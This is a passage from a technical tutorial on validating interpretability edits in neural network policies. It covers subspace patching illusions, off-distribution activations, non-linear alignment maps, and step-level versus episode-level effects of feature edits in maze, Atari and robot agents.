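This edit gives the base the source's value along *v* and leaves everything perpendicular to *v* unchanged. Let *v* weight B and D equally, so that *v* = (0, 1, 1)/√2 with the units in the order A, B, D. The base has the goal on the left, which gives the state (−1, −1, 0), and the source has it on the right, which gives (1, 1, 0). The difference, (2, 2, 0), has a component of √2 along *v*, so the edit adds √2 times *v*, or (0, 1, 1). The state becomes (−1, 0, 1) and the logit is −2 + 4 = 2.

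| Swapped in from the goal-right level | A | B | D | P(right) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −1 | −1 | 0 | 0.12 |
| A | 1 | −1 | 0 | 0.88 |
| B | −1 | 1 | 0 | 0.12 |
| D | −1 | −1 | 0 | 0.12 |
| B and D as whole units | −1 | 1 | 0 | 0.12 |
| The direction that weights B and D equally | −1 | 0 | 1 | 0.88 |

The last swap works as well as swapping A, although the policy never uses B and D never varies. B differs between the two levels and D influences the action, but only the edit connects them. Swapping either one alone doesn't change the action, because B has a weight of zero and D is 0 in both levels.

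Running more levels would not reveal the error. The reverse swap lowers P(right) from 0.88 to 0.12, so the direction has the same interchange intervention accuracy as A, four out of four.

A search for the direction with the strongest effect would even return a mixture instead of A. Swapping along A raises the logit by 4, but swapping along the best direction of length 1, roughly 0.71A + 0.44B + 0.55D, raises it by 8.3. A probe with a penalty on large weights would give D no weight, and the difference between two levels has no component along D. The risk of a false positive is therefore greatest when the experimenter trains a direction for its effect on behaviour.

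### The dispute over subspace patching

The example comes from *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* by Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023). They call a direction like B "causally disconnected" and one like D "dormant". Their toy network is the policy above with the outgoing weights halved and no final conversion to a probability. They also looked for the effect in GPT-2 small, on the task about John, Mary and the drink, where the feature was the order of the two names.

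They trained directions with *distributed alignment search*, which adjusts a direction until swaps along it produce the intended output. One direction was in a layer that earlier work had found to contribute little to the task. The other was in the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output. They then repeated each swap without the part of the direction that the relevant later components cannot read, and also swapped everything at that location. A swap that removes 100 per cent of the model's preference for the right name leaves it indifferent between the two:

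| Swap | Preference removed | Predictions changed to the other name |
|---|---|---|
| Unimportant layer, trained direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same, without the unread part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| The whole layer | −8% | 0.0% |
| Residual stream, trained direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same, without the unread part | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| The whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |

The direction in the unimportant layer behaves like the mixture of B and D, since it loses most of its effect without the unread part and swapping the whole layer has no such effect. The direction in the residual stream passes both tests. Makelov and colleagues also built a version of the unimportant layer with random weights, trained a direction on its activations, and added the resulting change to the real layer's output. This reduced the preference even more than the direction from the real layer did, so the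 search's success depended little on what that layer had learned.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object to calling such results illusions, because they see them as facts about how a network spreads information over many units. Their main technical argument is that removing the unread part can also make a direction that the network really uses fail the test. In the constructed policy, lowering A by 2 and raising D by 1 leaves the logit unchanged, so the later layers cannot read that combination. A's direction lies partly along it, and without that part, a swap along A's direction keeps only 20 per cent of its effect on the logit.

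The same calculation for the mixture of B and D leaves 40 per cent, so in this policy the false feature does better on the test than the real one. The result also depends on whether we rescale what remains of each direction to length 1. If we do, both swaps regain their full effect. Rescaling therefore makes the real feature's direction look better, whereas Wu and colleagues expected it to look worse. Because the policy outputs a single logit, what remains always points along the outgoing weights, so the test with rescaling cannot distinguish any two directions. This limitation is less severe in GPT-2, where the layer feeds 768 outputs.

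Wu and colleagues also consider 4.2 per cent a failure to find anything, since their own studies routinely reach far higher accuracy. They point out that a measure based on log-probabilities can show a large effect when behaviour hardly changes. For example, a swap that lowers the probability of the right name from 0.505 to 0.5025 removes about half of the preference but does not change the prediction. Makelov and colleagues defend the measure by arguing that several components usually share a job, so one that halves the preference is important even if it cannot reverse the prediction alone.

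The reply is convincing that a direction can be genuine even if part of it is unread. Its point about low accuracy in GPT-2 is less reassuring, because the mixture of B and D has perfect accuracy. The remaining disagreement is about what a successful swap is supposed to show. Changing the mixture does change the action, but the policy does not rely on the mixture in ordinary operation, because D never varies then.

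Makelov and colleagues concede that the choice of units matters. If we describe their toy network's hidden layer along rotated axes, the false direction looks like the faithful one. They also consider that a layer might contain two real features whose effects cancel. In the constructed policy, we could say that the direction B + D pushes right when the goal is on the right, and that B − D pushes left by the same amount. They think this is an unlikely account of GPT-2, partly because the search also succeeded with random weights. Another reason to prefer the original units in most small policies is that each unit applies its own cut-off at zero, while a rotated axis does not.

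### States that no situation produces

The edited state (−1, 0, 1) does not occur in any level. *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) examines how often interventions create such off-distribution activations. Even copying a whole unit from a real situation can create one. If the ordinary values of two units fill a disc of radius 1, the states (1, 0) and (0, 1) both lie on its edge, but combining the first unit of one with the second unit of the other gives (1, 1), which lies outside. The paper proves that a box aligned with the units is the only convex shape for which such combinations always stay inside.

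Grant and colleagues then tested three kinds of edit in language models: adding the average difference between two conditions, replacing activations with an SAE's reconstruction, and swapping trained subspaces. In each case, the edited states differed more from the natural ones than a comparison set of natural states did. They acknowledge that studies using these methods can still be right, because some departures do no harm.

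They call a departure harmless if the later layers give the same output with or without it, as with any change to unit B. They call it "pernicious", or harmful, if it activates a hidden pathway, a part of the network that is inactive in ordinary operation, or if it changes behaviour only in situations nobody tested. Whether a departure is harmful can depend on the claim being made.

Their example of a hidden pathway uses the average difference between two groups of states, a common steering vector. Four activations feed three units, and we can read a positive total from these units as "go right":

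| Ordinary states for "right" | Ordinary states for "left" |
|---|---|
| (1, 0, 1, 0) | (0, 0, 1, 0) |
| (0, 1, 1, 0) | (0, 0, 1, 1) |

The third unit adds the first two activations, subtracts the other two, and outputs the result if it is positive, otherwise 0. It outputs 0 in all four states. The average difference between the groups is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). Adding this to the "left" state (0, 0, 1, 0) gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5), which raises the third unit to 0.5 while the other two stay at 0. The network now goes right, but only because of a unit it never normally uses to make that decision. So adding an average difference leaves unchanged any unit in the same layer that is inactive in every state, but it can activate such a unit in the next layer.

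When Grant and colleagues added a third action to this network, the edit also made that action easier to trigger. With their weights, the edited network chose it once another input passed 0.75, while ordinary states would need that input to be at least 1.25. An experimenter who kept the input low would see only the intended change from left to right. This is a reason to test an edit to a maze policy in corridors, dead ends and open junctions, not only at the squares where it seemed to work.

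Swapping a whole unit can also give a false positive without any silent part. Grant and colleagues describe a network whose output is

y = h₁ − h₂ + ½h₃ + ½h₄

where h₁ and h₂ are always equal in ordinary operation and therefore cancel. Only h₃ and h₄ determine the decision, which depends on the sign of *y*. The base state (1, 1, 1, 1) gives *y* = 1. Copying h₂ from the source (3, 3, −1, −1) gives (1, 3, 1, 1) and *y* = −1, so the decision reverses, even though h₁ and h₂ together never affect it. Copying both leaves *y* at 1. They think exact cancellation of this kind is unlikely in practical models, but it shows that a value taken from a real situation is not automatically safe.

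### When the edited state looks normal

An edit can also mislead when it produces an ordinary state. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) gives a hypothetical example in which a neuron added to a language model records whether a sentence is about a man or a woman but has no outgoing weights. The model also has a direction that makes it write "is" or "are". A search that links the neuron to this direction can make it appear that the model uses the subject's gender to choose between the two verbs. Unlike D, the direction that changes the output is one the model uses all the time.

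Suppose G is the colour of the maze's border, −1 for green and +1 for red, and P(right) depends only on A, as in the original policy. A linear map can describe the state by G and A, as usual, or by G and A − G. Both descriptions contain the same information, but they give different swaps. Take a base with a green border and the goal on the left, so that G = −1, A = −1 and A − G = 0. The source also has the goal on the left, but its border is red. Replacing the base's G with 1 while holding A − G at 0 also changes A to 1. P(right) rises from 0.12 to 0.88 because A has changed, but the agent appears to turn right because the border is red.

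The resulting state looks normal, because A and G are both 1 whenever a red maze has its goal on the right. The error is that the edit changed A even though A had the same value in the base and the source.

In experiments on grammatical agreement and two-digit addition, distributed alignment search found such "parasite features" using linear maps only slightly more flexible than rotations. Restricting a search to linear maps is therefore not enough to prevent them.

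### Checking an edit

An experimenter can look for these errors by recording the layer's activations over perhaps 10,000 steps of ordinary play and comparing each edited state with the recordings. Four comparisons are useful:

1. Swap every unit that the direction draws on, as whole units from the same source. If the direction changes the action and the whole units do not, the direction may be joining unrelated parts.
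2. List each unit's value in the base, in the source and after the edit. A unit that has the same value in the base and the source should not move much.
3. Find the percentile of each edited value among the recorded values.
4. Measure the distance from the edited state to the nearest recorded state, and compare it with the same distance for ordinary states left out of the recordings.

These are the results for the three constructed cases:

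| Comparison | B and D joined | Border colour joined to A | One of a cancelling pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole units | Exposes it | Exposes it | Misses it |
| Base, source and edited values | Exposes it | Exposes it | Misses it |
| Percentile | Exposes it | Misses it | Misses it |
| Distance to ordinary states | Exposes it | Misses it | Exposes it |

Percentiles are the easiest to report, and they would have flagged most of the single-channel edits that redirected the Heist agent. But they miss gaps in the middle of a range. Unit A, for example, is always −1 or 1. Mean ablation sets it to 0, which is near the middle of its range but never occurs. For a feature whose values have two separate peaks, resampling is safer than mean ablation, and a histogram is more informative than a percentile.

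Distance has the opposite weakness, because a large edit can barely change the total distance across a large layer. Suppose each of the maze layer's 32,768 activations typically differs by 0.1 from its value in the nearest recorded state. The total distance is then 0.1 × √32,768, or about 18.1. Raising one activation by a further 5.5, roughly the size of the edit to channel 55, only increases the distance to about 18.9. It is better to measure distance within the edited channels, after dividing each activation by its standard deviation. If a unit never varies, its standard deviation is zero and the division is impossible, so any change to that unit counts as off-distribution.

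Grant and colleagues propose a procedure for distinguishing harmless departures from natural states from harmful ones. It takes the natural states that have the intended value, finds those nearest the edited state, and estimates the directions in which they vary. It treats whatever part of the edited state lies outside those directions as the departure, then adds that departure to many natural states and checks whether the output changes. They warn that the procedure is only an approximation.

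The procedure fails on the mixture of B and D. The intended value is "goal on the right", whose natural state is (1, 1, 0). The edited state (−1, 0, 1) differs from it by (−2, −1, 1), which changes the logit by 2 × (−2) + 4 × 1 = 0. The procedure would therefore classify this difference as harmless. That is correct for the final action but not for the claim about how the policy chooses it, because D now produces the action instead of A. The result is different if the procedure uses natural states from both kinds of level. These lie on a line through (−1, −1, 0) and (1, 1, 0), and the part of the edited state outside that line is (−0.5, 0.5, 1), which changes the logit by 3.

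### Keeping edits within the natural range

The simplest way to keep an edit natural is to use only values the feature takes in the recordings, ideally in situations similar to the base.

Another approach is to move the edited state back among the natural ones. In the example with the third unit, this means replacing (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) with the nearest average of "right" states, (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0). The third unit no longer activates and the network no longer goes right, which Grant and colleagues take as confirmation that the original effect came from moving the state away from the natural ones. But the new state is also unnatural. It lies halfway between two natural "right" states, and the network goes right in both of them but not at the midpoint. A null result after such a correction can therefore be a false negative, so a recorded state is a safer replacement than an average.

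Grant and colleagues apply their remedy while training the direction. They average natural states that have the values the edit should produce, then add a penalty that grows with the edited state's distance from this average. In a language model with 7 billion parameters, a small penalty brought the edited states closer to the natural ones without lowering the accuracy of the swaps.

They also tested a version of the penalty on a small artificial network with ten classes, where they knew the two features that mattered. Training for the right output alone left a distance of 0.032 between edited and natural states along those features. Training with the penalty alone reduced it to 0.007. Accuracy was above 99 per cent in both cases. The directions trained with the penalty also worked better on classes left out of training. Across 30 training runs, accuracy on those classes was about 0.3 percentage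 points lower for each additional 0.01 of distance.

The improvement is real but small, and according to the paper, a smaller distance reduces the risk of hidden pathways without eliminating it. The penalty also requires natural states with the intended combination of values. In a maze study, the experimenter has to build levels that produce these states, and can then take the values for an ordinary swap directly from those levels.

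### When a search can match anything

Distributed alignment search usually looks for directions, but the same idea works with more flexible maps. The experimenter transforms the hidden state with a reversible function, swaps some of the transformed numbers, and transforms the result back. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that if the function can take any form, this can match a network to any algorithm for the task it performs. The theorem rests on five assumptions:

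| Assumption | What it means for a policy |
|---|---|
| The possible inputs are countable | True of screens made of pixels with a finite number of colours |
| Every layer keeps different inputs distinct | No two observations give the same hidden state |
| Every layer can lead to every output | Some hidden state produces each action |
| The network's parts can follow the order of the algorithm's steps | There are enough layers and units for the variables |
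| The network solves the task | The policy and the algorithm choose the same actions |

If every observation has its own hidden state, the hidden state identifies the observation. A sufficiently flexible map can then memorise the goal location for each hidden state and, after the swap, write back whatever hidden state leads to the required action. The swap succeeds because of what the map has memorised, rather than because of how the policy represents the goal. A probe that memorises arbitrary labels has the same problem, but here the map also determines the policy's next action.

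Some small policies do not meet these assumptions. In Norton's Pong agent with three live units, two different screens may well leave all three at zero, and no map can then recover which screen the agent saw. The maze policy does not always reach the cheese, so it does not meet the last assumption for the algorithm "go to the cheese".

The experiments show that the problem can arise even when some of the assumptions fail. Sutter and colleagues trained small networks to judge whether two pairs of vectors were either both equal or both unequal. With linear maps, swaps of the variables "the first pair is equal" and "the second pair is equal" worked much worse in the third layer than in earlier ones, which suggests that the information had changed form by then. With non-linear maps, the swaps worked almost perfectly in every layer, so a finding about where a network holds a variable can depend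 on the map. Even in untrained networks, the most flexible maps exceeded 80 per cent accuracy in the best of five runs, on a task with two possible answers.

In Pythia, a family of language models, non-linear maps also matched the proposed algorithm perfectly in models with random weights, on a version of the task with John and Mary. A model with 410 million parameters could do the task only after about 3,000 training steps, but an eight-layer map was nearly perfect at every stage of training. The accuracy of linear maps rose roughly in step with the model's own.

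That last result favours linear maps, but the paper acknowledges that it cannot justify this choice formally. Some networks seem to hold information in non-linear form, which a linear search would miss. The dilemma in the paper's title is that an unrestricted search can find a feature that is not there, restricting it can cause it to overlook a real one, and no principle determines how much to restrict it.

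### Simple maps and new situations

Philosophers faced a similar problem in deciding when a physical system carries out a computation. An early answer required only some mapping from the system's states to those of the computation, but critics replied that such mappings are too easy to find. In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) defend causal abstraction as an account of computation, but accept that looser limits on the mapping may allow too many claims about what a system represents. They argue that the choice of which mappings to allow is best studied together with generalisation and prediction. On this view, a mapping is justified by predicting what the system does in cases that were not used to choose it.

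The experiments on language models support this up to a point. The theorem guarantees that a perfect map exists, but not that anyone could learn it from limited data or that it would work on new inputs. Sutter and colleagues found that the non-linear map did well on unseen sentences with familiar names, but failed when the test names differed from the training names. So the test cases have to differ from the training cases in whatever details a lookup table would depend on. For a maze policy, the experimenter should fit the map with the cheese in some squares and test it with the cheese in others, then do the same with wall layouts, because holding out random mazes would not be enough.

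A trained direction in a layer as large as the maze network's can overfit just as a probe can, so its success in the mazes used for training is almost no evidence that it drives the policy's behaviour. It is sensible to try whole units or channels first, then a direction from a probe, then a trained direction, and to report the accuracy at each stage. If only the trained direction works, the result needs the strictest tests, because that search is the most flexible. As with a probe, the experimenter should also run the search on an untrained policy.

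Testing in new levels does not expose every false feature. B follows the side of the goal in every level, so the mixture of B and D works as well in new levels as in old ones, and so does the map that ties the border colour to A. Both are linear, and only swapping whole units reveals that they are false. Mini and colleagues swapped whole channels that they had chosen by eye, without training a map. Their result therefore cannot come from an overfitted search, although the eleven swapped channels could still have combined with the other 117 in ways that no maze produces.

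## From a change in one action to a change over an episode

A policy's actions affect what it observes next. If an edit makes the mouse turn left at a junction where it would have gone right, the next image shows the mouse in a different corridor, and its later decisions start from there. One changed action can therefore alter the whole episode, although the policy may also correct it within a few moves. *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026), which studies language models that play games against each other, warns that an experimenter who changes one output without rerunning the play that follows may miss the consequence.

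### Two measures of an effect

The step-level effect is the change in the action probabilities when the observation stays the same. A common measure is the total variation distance, for which Schulman, Levine and colleagues (2015), in *Trust Region Policy Optimization*, give this formula:

D(o) = ½ Σₐ |π_edited(a | o) − π(a | o)|

The distance is 0 if the edit changes nothing and 1 if the two versions never choose the same action. Setting A to 0 in the two-unit policy gives ½ × (0.38 + 0.38) = 0.38. To measure the distance in ordinary play, we record observations from unedited runs and pass each one through the network with and without the edit. If the agent has a memory, as the Sokoban agent does, both versions must start from the same memory.

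The episode-level effect is the change in some outcome over whole rollouts, such as how often the mouse reaches the cheese. Three constructed levels show how far the two measures can come apart:

| Level | Step-level effect | Success without the edit | Success with the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open room | 0.80 wherever two moves lead closer to the goal | 100% | 100% |
| Ledge of 50 steps | 0.03 at every step | 95% | 21% |
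| Corridor of 50 steps with one fork | 0.80 at the fork, 0 elsewhere | 90% | 10% |

In the open room, the goal is five squares up and five to the right. The mouse moves right with probability 0.9 and up with probability 0.1. The edit swaps these probabilities, but every route the mouse can take still has ten moves. On the ledge, the edit lowers the chance of a safe step from 0.999 to 0.969, so the chance of 50 safe steps in a row falls from 0.999⁵⁰ = 0.95 to 0.969⁵⁰ = 0.21. In the corridor, the average distance is 0.8 / 50 = 0.016, yet the edit determines where the mouse ends up.

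Schulman and colleagues use an exact formula that connects the two measures. If later rewards count as much as earlier ones, then

change in expected reward = average over edited episodes of Σₜ Adv(oₜ, aₜ)

Adv(o, a), the *advantage* of an action, is the extra reward the unedited policy would expect from taking that action and then continuing as usual, compared with choosing as usual from the start. In the open room, both useful moves have an advantage of zero, so shifting probability between them doesn't change the expected reward. On the ledge, a fall loses almost all of the expected reward.

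We have to average over the steps that the edited policy reaches. If we use the steps that the unedited mouse reaches on the ledge, the formula predicts that success will fall by 143 percentage points, even though it started at only 95 per cent. The unedited mouse nearly always reaches the later steps, so the formula counts the full loss in success at each of them, but the edited mouse has usually fallen by then and cannot fall again. Step-level effects measured in ordinary play therefore cannot replace running the edited policy.

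The distances between two policies at individual states do limit how large the episode-level effect can be. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017) derives a bound on the change in reward that depends on the average distance between the policies. A simpler bound follows from a fact in the proof by Schulman and colleagues, that with suitable shared random numbers, two policies at a distance D choose the same action with probability 1 − D. If D is never above 0.03 and the game has no other randomness, the two versions are still on the same path after 50 steps with a probability of at least 0.97⁵⁰, or about 0.22. The success rate can therefore change by at most 78 percentage points, and on the ledge it changes by 74.

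The damage from a wrong move depends mainly on whether the agent can recover. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) describes the worst case, in which an agent loses the step where it makes its first mistake and every step after it. Suppose an edit causes a mistake at 1 per cent of steps. In an episode of 50 steps, an agent that recovers at once loses half a step on average, while an agent that never recovers loses 10.9. Doubling the episode to 100 steps raises these losses to 1 and 37.2.

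### Running the same episode twice

The edit's effect is easiest to isolate by running the policy with and without the edit on the same levels, using the same random numbers. To choose an action in the two-unit policy, the program can draw a number *u* between 0 and 1 and choose right if *u* is below P(right). With the goal on the right, setting A to 0 lowers P(right) from 0.88 to 0.50. Both versions go right if *u* is below 0.50, and both go left if it is above 0.88. The edit therefore changes the action only when *u* is between 0.50 and 0.88. This happens in 38 per cent of draws, which equals the total variation distance between the two action distributions. With separate random numbers, the two versions would differ in 50 per cent of draws, and even two unedited copies would differ in 21 per cent.

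Reusing a seed does not guarantee this match. A program usually takes its random numbers from a single sequence in order. Suppose a game uses an extra random number whenever the agent opens a chest. If only the edited agent opens a chest, every later draw shifts by one place, and an enemy on the other side of the map may move differently for reasons unrelated to the feature.

*Realizing Common Random Numbers* (Buffalo, Pearson and Klein, 2026) discusses this problem in epidemic simulations. The paper's solution is to compute each random number from the seed and the identity of the event, such as "the move of enemy 3 at step 12", so that it doesn't depend on earlier events. The paper also describes a placebo check, which adds random draws but changes nothing else. For a policy, we could write the feature's own value back into the network and draw one unused random number. If the run then differs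 from the unedited one, the two runs are no longer using the same random numbers for the same events. An identical run suggests that the random numbers match but does not prove that they always will.

Matched runs also make the estimate more precise. With Y₁ as the outcome with the edit, Y₀ as the outcome without it, and M pairs of runs, the variance of the estimated effect is

[Var(Y₁) + Var(Y₀) − 2 Cov(Y₁, Y₀)] / M

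In the 1,000 paired mazes with channel 121 set to zero, the two variances add up to about 0.49, and the covariance is about 0.16. Sharing the mazes therefore reduced the numerator to about 0.18, which helps nearly as much as tripling the number of mazes. *Noise-free comparison of stochastic agent-based simulations using common random numbers* (Klein, Abeysuriya and colleagues, 2024) reports that matching random numbers event by event cut the number of simulations needed more than tenfold in some applications. The gain is probably smaller for edits that send the agent somewhere else early, because the two runs then share few events.

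### Editing one step, a stretch or the whole episode

An edit at a single step shows how much one decision matters, but the edit must be repeated at every step to show what the policy does if the feature stays wrong. Grushin, Woods and colleagues (2024), in *Criticality and Safety Margins for Reinforcement Learning*, developed a procedure for Atari agents that covers both cases and any number of steps in between. They replaced *n* actions in a row with random ones, let the policy resume, and measured the lost reward. In Pong, a wrong move hardly matters while the ball is far away, because the agent has time to correct it, but it can lose the agent a point when the ball is close.

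Their procedure needs little change to test a feature:

1. Run the unedited policy up to step *t* and save the state of the game, along with the agent's memory if it has one.
2. Continue without an edit for *h* steps and record the outcome.
3. Go back to the saved state, apply the edit for *n* steps, remove it, and continue until *h* steps have passed.
4. Repeat with other random numbers and average the difference.

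If the game cannot save its state but is deterministic, the experimenter can replay the same actions from the start. Grushin and colleagues also show how to choose *h*. If an agent discounts later rewards by a factor γ per step and the differences in reward are spread evenly over time, stopping after *h* steps misses a share γʰ of the effect. With γ = 0.99, the experimenter must run at least 299 steps to miss no more than 5 per cent of the effect.

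Running step 3 with random actions, as they did, gives a comparison. If setting a feature to "left" lowers the reward as much as acting at random does, the drop is weak evidence for the label. The comparison also helps in choosing *t*, since an edit is unlikely to affect the reward at a time when random actions do not.

*Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies* shows how much the duration of an edit can matter. The policy in this test, π0.5, turns camera images and a written instruction into movements of a robot arm. It has about 3 billion parameters, more than 800 times as many as the maze network. The researchers set one selected SAE feature per task to zero for different periods. They used 12 simulated tasks, with 15 starting positions each from which the unedited policy had succeeded:

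| Feature and period | Success |
|---|---|
| Selected feature, last 10 steps before the usual finish | 83.9% |
| Selected feature, last 30 steps | 71.1% |
| Selected feature, an earlier 30 steps | 58.3% |
| Selected feature, whole episode | 16.7% |
| Random feature, last 30 steps | 91.7% |

The random feature gives a fairer baseline than 100 per cent, because a policy that succeeded once from a starting position may fail from it the next time, even without an edit. Compared with that baseline, editing the selected feature over the last 30 steps lowered the success rate by about 21 percentage points. The much larger drop over a whole episode may partly reflect accumulated errors. The researchers note that a lasting edit can drive the robot into situations it rarely meets. The earlier period also differed in more than timing, because they chose it for having the highest activation of the feature.

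The Sokoban agent replanned once the edit stopped. If an agent instead keeps to its new course, the edit may have changed its memory, or may only have moved the agent to a place from which the new course is best. To separate these explanations, we can run an unedited copy of the network on the same observations and replace the agent's memory with the copy's when the edit stops. If the agent still keeps to the new course, its changed position is enough to explain it.

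### Outcomes that the label predicts

Total reward is a poor measure of what a feature stands for, because almost any damage to the policy lowers it. In an extreme case, Norton's Pong agents always scored −21 without their active units. A better measure is an outcome we would expect if the feature's label were correct, but not from general damage.

Suppose the cheese is at the right-hand end of a maze, and we set the feature "the cheese is on the right" to its value for cheese on the left. Either of two results could follow:

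| Where the mouse ends up | No edit | Edit redirects the mouse | Edit confuses the mouse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right-hand end, with the cheese | 90% | 15% | 15% |
| Left-hand end | 5% | 80% | 10% |
| Neither | 5% | 5% | 75% |

The reward falls by the same amount in both cases, but only the redirected mouse supports the label.

The robot study also measured specific outcomes, such as how high π0.5 lifted a bowl when putting it on a stove. Multiplying one selected feature by 1.5 raised the bowl's maximum height by 0.9 cm compared with no edit, and by 2.2 cm compared with multiplying a random feature by the same factor. The success rate did not reliably change. Editing a second feature raised a milk carton higher than no edit did, but no higher than editing a random feature did, so the effect was not specific to that feature. In an earlier screening, one of the features that raised a bowl the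 most, by 6.1 cm, had been chosen at random, so a feature can control a movement without having been selected for it.

An edit can also change a robot's movements without making it fail the task. In OpenVLA, another robot policy, the researchers compared edited and unedited runs that had both succeeded. Removing a selected feature shifted the arm's path by an average of 4.5 cm, compared with 1.8 cm for a random feature.

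### Scoring features by rollouts in robot policies

The same study used rollouts to compare ways of choosing features. OpenVLA has about 7 billion parameters, and both robot policies learned largely from demonstrations, so their numbers may not carry over to small agents trained on rewards. The researchers selected SAE features whose activation jumps or briefly peaks at recurring moments in the arm's movement, such as a grasp. They compared these with random "live" features, meaning features that are active in at least one episode. They set each feature to zero for whole episodes, one at a time:

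| Success rate | OpenVLA, last layer | π0.5, vision and language layers | π0.5, action layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 68.0% | 96.7–96.8% | 96.4% |
| Selected features | 48.8% | 94.2–96.0% | 0–15.2% |
| Random live features | 68.7% | 95.8–96.3% | 73.0–95.7% |

Three of the five selected features account for nearly all of the loss in OpenVLA. In the vision and language layers of π0.5, removing a single feature has little effect. These layers still matter, because removing 16 random features at once from the first of them lowered success by 16 to 90 percentage points, depending on the set of tasks. In the action layers, removing nearly any selected feature stopped the robot from succeeding, even when the researchers had selected the feature only for its high average activation. With success so close to zero, the test cannot rank these features or support their labels.

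The random features also do not control for the size of the edit, which is larger for strongly active features. In another test, the researchers reduced a selected feature by 40 per cent and, for comparison, moved the activations equally far in other directions. In the last action layer of π0.5, reducing the feature lowered success from 99 to 77 per cent, while moving the activations along the best match among 64 random directions lowered it to 89 per cent. An edit of this size therefore does considerable damage by itself, but reducing the feature does more. In OpenVLA, none of these smaller edits had a clear effect.

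An SAE can also ruin a rollout even when no feature is edited. When the researchers replaced the activations in layer 24 of OpenVLA with the SAE's reconstruction, which explained 99.8 per cent of their variance, success fell from 68 per cent to 0.2 per cent. OpenVLA chooses each part of a movement from 256 discrete steps, so a small error can change which step it picks. The robot typically almost stopped moving, so the camera image stopped changing and the policy kept producing the same tiny movements. The edits above avoid this problem by keeping the original activations and adding only the change that the edit makes to the reconstruction. Researchers who replace a small policy's activations with a reconstruction should first check that the agent can still play with no feature edited.

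Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026), in *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, count an SAE feature as a mechanism only if it has the same effect when they inject it and run the policy. They studied six robot policies with between 80 million and 7 billion parameters. Removing a single feature had no effect in 28 to 92 per cent of concept and task combinations. They attribute this to concepts being spread over several features.

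In their main experiment, the researchers recorded activations during one task and injected them at every step of another. With π0.5, the movements matched the recorded task more closely than the current one in 99.6 per cent of comparisons, excluding near ties. On a real robot arm, the injection made the policy perform the recorded task in 26 of 26 runs in one direction and 18 of 26 in the other. Random vectors of the same length did so in 0 of 25 and 1 of 23. When the researchers moved the object 10 to 15 cm, the arm still went to the object's old position in all 50 runs.

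They conclude that the policy stores movements tied to fixed positions. But the edit overwrites the last two of the 18 action layers at every step, so little information about the new scene can reach the output, and the arm almost has to repeat the recorded movement. Injecting the activations for a few steps and then letting the policy continue unedited would better test whether its movements depend on the object's position.

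A feature can be associated with success without causing it. *When Internal Feedback Goodharts* (2026) describes SAE features in Octo, a robot policy, that were associated with good outcomes in a small pilot. The researchers generated several short sequences of actions at a time and carried out the one that scored highest on these features. The chosen sequences scored well above randomly chosen ones, but the robot succeeded from only one of four starting seeds. It also succeeded from only one seed when sequences were chosen at random, and from only one when they were chosen by random features. The ordinary policy succeeded from all four.

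One success in four seeds is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 1 to 81 per cent, so the experiment could have missed a moderate advantage over random choices. It also used feature scores to choose between actions and did not set the features inside the network. It therefore tests whether the features are a useful guide to success, and a feature could fail that test but still influence what the policy does.

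### Shifting the actions instead of the features

Kekić, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Nonlinear Causal Reductions to Explain Reinforcement Learning Policies*, look for causes of success without opening the network. They add a small random shift to every action a policy takes and record the total reward, Y. They then train a simplified model with a single cause, Z, which summarises the states and actions of the whole episode:

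Y = αZ + noise

A second function translates the shifts in the actions into a shift in Z. Training adjusts both functions until the simplified model responds to shifts almost as the real episodes do. To keep Z readable, the researchers build it as a sum of contributions from each variable at each time, which they can draw as heatmaps.

They tried this on two policies that swing a pendulum upright. One earned more reward when swinging clockwise than anticlockwise, although the task is symmetrical. The other failed to hold the pendulum steady, and the model correctly indicated that more torque in the negative direction near the end would help. For a robot arm that plays table tennis, the model linked low rewards to swinging forward too early. It also indicated that balls towards the outer edge of the table were harder to return, and the positions of 400 missed balls were consistent with this.

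The researchers prove that, for a certain class of systems, an exact simplified model is unique apart from its scale and starting point, but this guarantee does not cover systems in general. Policies that work from images may also need an extra step to turn pixels into meaningful variables.

The model cannot identify which hidden feature drives the behaviour. Two networks that give the same action probabilities for every observation will respond identically to shifts in their actions, even if one relies on unit A and the other on unit B. The Go experiment that replaced an agent's moves with random ones had the same limitation. The method is more useful for choosing what to measure. If it shows that torque near the top determines whether the pendulum stays up, an experimenter can test whether a feature labelled "the pendulum is tipping over" changes the torque there.

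An experimenter could also apply the shifts to the hidden features, with the feature's value as a variable in the model. That would test the features directly if the shifts stay within the features' ordinary range and the target is an outcome that the label predicts.

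## Tracing what writes the feature and what reads it

If an experimenter sets a feature to "left" and the agent turns left, the experimenter knows that the feature can change the action. The edit doesn't show what on the screen normally sets the feature, because it overrides whatever that is. It can also give a false picture of which weights the later layers use to turn the feature into a move. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) explains that an edit can succeed through computation that never occurs in natural runs.

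*The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2024) favours defining a mechanism as it is defined in the study of causality, as a causal chain from a cause to an effect. The paper calls the variables in between mediators. In a policy, the chain runs from something in the observation, through the feature, to the action.

Knowing what writes and reads a feature also helps predict what editing it will do. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) describes a preliminary comparison in language models, in which features with similar activating examples and favoured outputs could still have different causal effects. Information about each feature's downstream connections improved predictions of these effects, but large errors remained.

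### Blocking one path at a time

Suppose a Sokoban policy has a plan for a box, *b*, and a planned step for the agent, *g*. Each is −1 for left and +1 for right. The agent's step copies the plan for the box, so *g* = *b*, and the action depends on both:

P(right) = 1 / (1 + e^−L), with L = 3g + b

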